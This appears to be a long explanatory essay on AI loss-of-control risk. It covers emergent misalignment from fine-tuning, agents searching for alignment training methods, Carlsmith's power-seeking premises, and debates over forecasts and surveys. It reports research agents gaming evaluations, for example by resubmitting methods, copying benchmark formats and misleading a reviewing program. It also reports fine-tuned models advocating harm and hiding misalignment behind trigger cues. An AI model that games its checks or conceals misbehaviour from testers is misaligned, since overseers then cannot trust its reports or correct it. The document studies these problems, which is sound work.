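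Even if Müller and Cannon were right about moral reflection, a system capable of it wouldn't necessarily be under human control. If it abandoned its developers' goals because it had found better ones, they could no longer direct it, however well it treated them. Müller and Cannon allow that such a system might conclude that human extinction was ethically best. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

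### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and it advocated the eradication of humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way.

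The effect was real but less common than the most striking results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked to show interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure and secure code. Only two of the open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models generally showed stronger effects, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. But in five of the seven open-model runs that produced the effect, stopping training early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

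Misalignment from training on reckless medical advice was harder to prevent. All 12 models in a second experiment became misaligned, and stopping the training early enough to prevent this always reduced task performance by more than 10%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and checked them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training, since a model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it hasn't generalised. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

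shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if the share of deceptive answers rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.5. The models' average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Part of the largest shift may reflect lost ability, because that model also did worse on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift.

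Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability. However, their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't check whether the effect becomes more consistent above 200 billion. It is therefore still unclear whether more capable models are more vulnerable.

They also found that a short test can miss the problem. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The study also cites work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A model can behave this way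 without planning to deceive its testers.

Emergent misalignment is at least partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on test questions with its activity on the fine-tuning examples, before any fine-tuning. The less similar they were, the less misaligned the model's answers became after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same content also caused about half as much misalignment when it was written as code instead of advice.

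Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the better a model learned its narrow task, the worse it usually behaved elsewhere. They varied the training schedule for a model learning to give risky financial advice, and found no schedule that taught the task equally well with much less misalignment. Early stopping worked better for Schreiber and Goldstein when the training data was code. The results may differ because the harmful lesson spreads more easily from financial and medical advice, which resemble the everyday questions in misalignment tests more closely than code does.

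The experiments support the view that generality makes control harder. A Go program trained on bad games would play badly, but it has no other behaviour to corrupt. A developer who changes one part of a general model's behaviour has to retest the rest, and again faces too many situations to test. But the researchers mostly used harmful or flawed data on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary training makes models broadly misaligned. They also still disagree about why the effects of that data spread.

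### AI agents that repair other models

If bad behaviour can spread through a model, good behaviour may too. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues worked with Anthropic to test whether AI agents could discover training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

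The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another scores √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20%, rather than 29%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

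The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected for wider testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an automated audit that simulated difficult conversations, the selected methods reduced almost every failure. The improvements carried over only when agents worked on several benchmarks rather than one.

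For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

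In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. So a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, at least on failures that people know how to measure. The score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had been working to improve, so it is weaker evidence about other behaviour.

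Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these methods appear in the reported results, but the researchers warn that an agent that optimized harder for a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

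The study shows that people can reduce known failures in general models without first making the models narrow, but not that they can find all the failures that matter. The agents need a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may not have one. If a model failed 300 times in a million uses, a benchmark of 500 representative questions would have only about a 14% chance of catching at least one failure, so the agents would usually see nothing to fix.

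## Estimates built step by step from an argument

Some forecasters turn arguments about AI into a single probability. They split an outcome into conditions that must all hold, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results, as in the first section's formula for general agents out of control.

Forecasters have no past cases of powerful AI to count, so they have to use subjective probabilities, which are numbers that express a person's degree of belief. Splitting the question into steps shows where two people disagree and lets readers replace any figure they find implausible, though the figures are still subjective.

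### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they are strategically aware, meaning they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. An APS system needn't be general, since one that excelled only at research would count if it also had the other two properties.

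| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
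| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises concern the path of development, and their combined probability is 52%. Premises 3 to 5 concern control, and their combined probability is 10.4% if the first two are true. The last premise is mostly a moral judgment, so the 5.4% in the fifth row is the closest figure to a probability of losing control.

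Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful. Collections of specialised systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler expected. On the third premise, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power under any circumstances. But developers might only need it to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and they can restrict those situations and test for problems first. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human power.

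In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. If he had become certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 9.9% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). He must therefore have raised at least one of the other four, or allowed more for disasters that don't fit the argument.

The same limit applies to updating his 2021 figures today. Agents that can finish a week's worth of programming make the first two premises look more likely, but raising those two probabilities can at most double the original estimate. A larger increase would require changing the figures for control too.

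The result is also sensitive to the figures Carlsmith chose. When he used low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Other people's figures

The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith (2023) reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares their median answers with his and shows the product of their medians.

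| Premises | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of development (1 and 2) | 52% | 72% |
| Control (3 to 5) | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Whether the loss of power is a catastrophe (6) | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought people were more likely to build these systems, but much less likely to lose control of them. Most of the gap comes from the fifth premise, which they put at only 5%. The totals alone don't show that the disagreement is mainly about control.

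When asked for the probability of all six premises together, they said 1%, five times the product of their answers. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he regarded the last premise as largely philosophical.

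Newer personal estimates also differ widely. Robins (2025) gives one in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, where P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does comparable harm. A later post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, includes a 30% chance that the current interest in preventing loss of control will succeed. The decimal places come from multiplying probabilities and aren't a sign of precision. Raising one probability in such a chain from 50% to 60% raises the final estimate by a fifth.

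### When the steps are correlated

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose that half of all possible worlds are dangerous, so that every step has a 90% chance, and half are safe, so that every step has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all six is much higher:

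P(all six) = (0.9^6 + 0.1^6) / 2 ≈ 27%

If the first step happens, we are probably in a dangerous world, which makes the second step more likely too.

| Step | Chance if the steps are independent | Chance if all depend on the kind of world, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 50% each | About 90% each |
| All six | 1.6% | 27% |

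Multiplying the figures in the last column gives the correct 27%. Forecasters go wrong when they give each step the probability it would have by itself.

For AI, the steps might all depend on how hard alignment is, or on how competent governments and companies are. Carlsmith's method allows for this dependence because he defined each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, but he warned that conditioning properly is hard. To estimate the fifth premise, for example, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems have already seized enough power to do $1 trillion of damage, and that nobody stopped them. A forecaster who considers this far-fetched may keep using expectations that such an event would have proved wrong.

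One step can also make the next less likely. A disaster might lead governments to ban some AI systems and companies to recall others, as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. Correlation can therefore make the true risk higher or lower than the simple product, depending on whether an early failure is more likely to reveal a general weakness or to prompt people to fix it.

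### "Dissolving" AI risk

Forecasters may also be very unsure about each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that this uncertainty makes a low risk more likely than people realise. Bates surveyed 42 people from the community concerned with AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises and asking them to assume that somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe.

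Bates then borrowed a method that Drexler and two colleagues had used to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. For each question, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results cluster near zero because a low answer reduces the product more than a high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one of them to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% increases it only to 7.8%.

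The headline result, a risk of 1.6%, depends on an unusual way of averaging. Bates converted each simulated probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and took their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

Commenters objected that no one should bet using this figure. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw from a bag with 1 red ball in 100 or one with 49 in 100. Your chance of drawing a red ball is the ordinary average, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so someone who relied on it would refuse a bet that wins $80 if the ball is red and loses $20 otherwise, even though the bet would gain $5 on average.

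This objection is correct. The 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of all the simulations was about 9.7%. (It is lower than 18.7% because the "typical" answers were themselves geometric means of odds, which in this survey were higher than ordinary averages.)

Bates described the simulations as worlds we might be living in, and a person who doesn't know which of those worlds is real should use the ordinary average. The case for the geometric mean of odds is that the data came from a survey, and some forecasters use that mean to combine several people's estimates of the same probability.

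Uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself reduce the overall probability. If the steps are independent, the average overall probability equals the product of the steps' average probabilities, however widely the answers vary. The simulation treated the steps as independent because it combined answers from different people. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may also expect AI to be hard to stop, and combining answers at random removes that link. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave a typical figure of 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying their answers. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

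The essay's advice to look at the whole range of results is still useful. An average risk of 10% could mean that the risk is about 10% in every plausible world, or that it is 1% in half of them and 19% in the other half. In the second case, it is worth spending money to find out which kind of world we are in, because the answer could change how much caution is justified. Bates recommended that funders do more research of this kind.

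### How the choice of steps changes the answer

A forecaster can lower an estimate just by adding steps. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, and ten steps at 90% give only 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledged this problem and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gave about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also noted that fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

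Nate Soares of MIRI objects to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith's version is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Soares considers ruin disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures could cause it, and puts its probability above 90%. In his view, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right:

- There has to be a way to use AGI that prevents others from causing a disaster, and a leading developer has to know about it.
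- That developer needs enough time to align its system, which is difficult if rivals are close behind.
- Researchers have to notice every fatal problem early enough to solve it.
- Managers have to tell real solutions from false ones while under pressure to release a product.
- Governments must not get in the way, and the technology must not leak to less careful groups.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly criticizes Carlsmith for framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe. It argues that forecasters should instead ask how people could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that avoids one through 2070 might still be in danger afterward.

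Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. A civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably do better on the others. He remains pessimistic because he thinks people have handled other crises badly, including the COVID-19 pandemic. His list also leaves out a step that would support a more optimistic estimate. As one commenter objected, he assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which others consider unlikely.

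Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival but reach a different structure. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** People ban the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
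4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it.

The plateaus concern the path of development, while alignment and oversight concern control. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control to AI alone.

Cappelen and colleagues show how much the result depends on the inputs. If each way of surviving has a 90% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.01%. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. They consider the 90% figure unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to keep the risk at or below 5%.

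Under Soares's structure, where survival requires all four conditions, the same 50% chance for each would put the risk at 93.75% rather than 6.25%. Correlation between the conditions brings the two results closer together. If every condition has a 90% chance in half of possible worlds and a 10% chance in the other half, the risk is about 67% when survival requires all four conditions and about 33% when it requires only one.

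The right structure depends partly on whether a single success would protect everyone. If a rival's unaligned system could still take over after one company aligns its own, every company that builds such a system has to align it. A ban has to hold in every country for as long as the danger lasts. Each of the four ways to survive therefore requires several things to go right, and a forecaster who treats it as a single event may be too optimistic.

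In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points to an error in the other direction, which is that a list of ways to survive may leave some out, and each omission makes the estimated risk too high. For example, many powerful AI systems might be misaligned and beyond human control, yet prevent each other from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a special case of oversight, but Dung replies that the possibility has to influence the number the forecaster chooses, and including it in a definition doesn't ensure that.

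Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Dung therefore suggests using them to set a lower bound on the risk and lists of survival stories to set an upper bound. If both estimates use the same definition of catastrophe and cover the same period, but someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. The bounds also depend on the individual probabilities, so even a complete list of survival stories would give the wrong answer if the forecaster misjudged how hard alignment is.

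Forecasters can also combine different routes by dividing the future into scenarios that don't overlap, multiplying the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability, and adding the results. The earlier calculation of extinction risk with and without government intervention used this method.

*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a project Sean Herrington led at AI Safety Camp in 2026, uses a tree of this kind. Readers enter their own probabilities for each branch. For example, a reader might assign a 30% chance to a world with one dominant AI, 50% to a world with many competing AI systems, and 20% to a world without powerful AI. If the reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% in the first, 10% in the second and zero in the third, the total risk is 12% + 5%, or 17%.

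*We made a map of the doom debate* explains that the tree also calculates how much each input affects the total. In the example, raising the risk in the dominant-AI world by ten percentage points would add three points to the total, while the same change in the competing-AI world would add five. Readers can use this to see which disagreements are worth investigating first. Someone still has to choose the scenarios, but the tree allows for several routes to catastrophe without requiring all of them to happen.

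### From pathways to probabilities

A careful account of how disasters could happen doesn't automatically produce a probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines four pathways: AI systems that act on unintended goals, people who misuse AI, organisations that fail to manage it safely, and competition that pushes companies to deploy it too soon. It describes the factors behind each, such as an AI system's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards.

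They reject a single formula that multiplies all the factors, because a zero for any factor would reduce the whole risk to zero, even though a criminal, for example, could do serious harm with an AI system that had no autonomy. Instead, they give each pathway its own score. They don't calibrate the scores against evidence or provide a way to convert them into probabilities, so a score of 0.6 would not mean a 60% chance of disaster.

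Sienicki and Sienicki introduce probabilities separately, with an equation that divides permanent disasters into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, if a catastrophe happens, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of power. The formula's last term covers cases such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that people can no longer reverse. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises fit roughly into the first term, since they cover the steps from very costly damage to a permanent loss of power. His argument leaves out gradual changes that never cause such damage.

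The equation is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers into it or estimate the probability of extinction. It can still prevent mistakes in judging safety measures. Suppose 10 in 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 8 of them. Q is 80%, and the overall risk of a permanent catastrophe is 2%. If better safeguards prevent 6 of the recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the permanent ones, 3 catastrophes remain, and humanity recovers from 2. The risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved to 1%, but Q has fallen to 67%, which could make the safeguards look harmful.

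## Forecasts, and whether they should guide policy

People can also forecast an outcome directly, without dividing it into steps. Researchers have asked AI experts, skilled forecasters, the public and language models for such forecasts. The human experts' median answers range from less than 1% to 25%, partly because the surveys asked about different outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these numbers are guesses and that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

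### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

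AI safety leaders gave higher figures in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include other causes, such as nuclear war. People who have chosen to work on these risks are also likely to rate them highly.

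Many of the figures in circulation come from two older exercises. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It repeated the survey in 2024 and said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it has apparently still not released them.

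| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
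| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. A journalist can make the survey sound mild by reporting the median or alarming by reporting the mean.

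LEAP's 10% is not an overall forecast either, because it assumes rapid progress. Ignoring the scenarios in between, someone who thought rapid and slow progress equally likely would put the risk at 6%, and someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put it at 3.6%.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. These figures are forecasts of a poll, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. An expert who felt sure of moderate progress, but expected colleagues to disagree about what they were seeing, could also have answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported the figure as a plain probability and corrected the wording after criticism.

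### How close the surveys come to loss of control

None of these questions measures the chance of an uncontrollable general intelligence. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, the disaster would pass LEAP's threshold. If an AI system took over every government and then treated people well, humanity would have lost control without anybody dying. The probability of losing control could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

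The forecasts also depend on the size of the disaster. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by the same date, the figures were 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress. The University of Queensland (2026) reports on a study in which experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. In that study, "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion.

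AI Impacts came closest to asking about control. In 2023, it asked a separate group of 661 researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Both figures are higher than those for the general question, although one way for AI to cause these outcomes can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the wording is the most likely explanation.

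The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that wording had a much larger effect among college graduates. When the question included the odds of some other unlikely events as examples, the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 63% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Respondents chose phrases rather than percentages, and "somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, so the poll shows how common the worry is but not how large people think the risk is.

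*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast people should develop AI, assumes a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control if development goes ahead at full speed. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so citing the paper as evidence of a 75% risk mistakes an assumption for a result.

Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% would be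 about 1% a year and Williams's 70% about 33% a year.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to do so. AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result, but it also means many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

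A researcher can put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential risk did not feature prominently. Researchers' views on policy don't show how likely they think extinction is, either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but they could want this for many reasons.

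### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely of four causes, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI.

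Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, despite their agreement. The models learned from much of the same text, which may well have included this question and the published answers to it. Their developers also trained them in how to respond to people. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

If the 241 answers were independent, their average would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. But if every model picked up the same error from the same sources, Kauk could not remove it from the average by asking more models. Three chatbots that each answer about 10% are probably repeating the same opinion.

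Two of the results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the cheapest end and 13% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same best estimate but a higher upper limit. Kauk considers it an open question whether these results reflect any understanding of what AI can do. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, although one might expect them to if the answers followed the models' growing abilities.

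### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on publishing certain AI models for anyone to download. They don't mind researchers or companies making the forecasts. But they argue that governments owe an explanation to the people burdened by the restrictions, and that a probability isn't an explanation. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before preparing for it.

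One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The insurer always has some choice about whom to include, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The probabilities of political events are harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at how often negotiations fail or countries withdraw from international agreements.

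Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for forecasters to estimate its probability from them. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes support a forecast when there are no past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. They can extend that relationship to asteroids large enough to darken the sky and destroy agriculture, a size they estimate partly with data from nuclear tests. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some forecasters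 have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, their estimates don't cover whether people could control AGI.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. A quarter of superforecasters put it at 0.12% or lower. Participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, yet few changed their minds. Their written reasons resembled ordinary speculation, for example that AI might persuade operators to hand over critical systems, or that it might go into space for resources and leave people alone.

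This is a strong case against treating any of the figures as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. An official who sets aside the AI safety leaders' 25% because nobody can justify it must do the same with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Why a track record doesn't settle it

People often trust weather forecasters without understanding their methods, because the forecasts are usually accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who forecast extinction can't earn trust through a track record in this way. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, the outcome is decades away, and nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. They also argue that ordinary scoring methods can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

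They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster by construction. To see whether anyone could tell, they use two common scoring methods. The Brier score gives each forecast a penalty:

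penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and F correctly forecasts 0.1% while G forecasts 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is 0.000001 and G's is 0.0001. An everyday forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Luck on that one question can outweigh G's mistake on about 4,000 rare events.

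With the floor at 1%, F's average advantage over all events is about 0.01³ / 3, or 0.0000003. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1 / N). That error becomes as small as F's advantage only when N is close to a trillion. The logarithmic score, which uses −ln(probability given to what happened) as the penalty, is more sensitive to rare events, but N would still have to be over a hundred million.

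These totals are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on those with a true chance below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either method. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts would concern such rare events, so a test using only rare events could be much shorter. Detecting exaggeration can therefore take far fewer than a trillion forecasts, but still far more than an ordinary forecasting record contains.

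Forecasts can be checked more directly when forecasters agree on a set of similar events. If they give each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the estimate is probably too high, by the same rule as for clean safety tests. An insurer can check an estimate this way using 300 similar drivers, but nobody can find a comparable set of chances for AI to wipe out humanity. The lack of a reference class therefore makes these forecasts hard to check as well as to produce.

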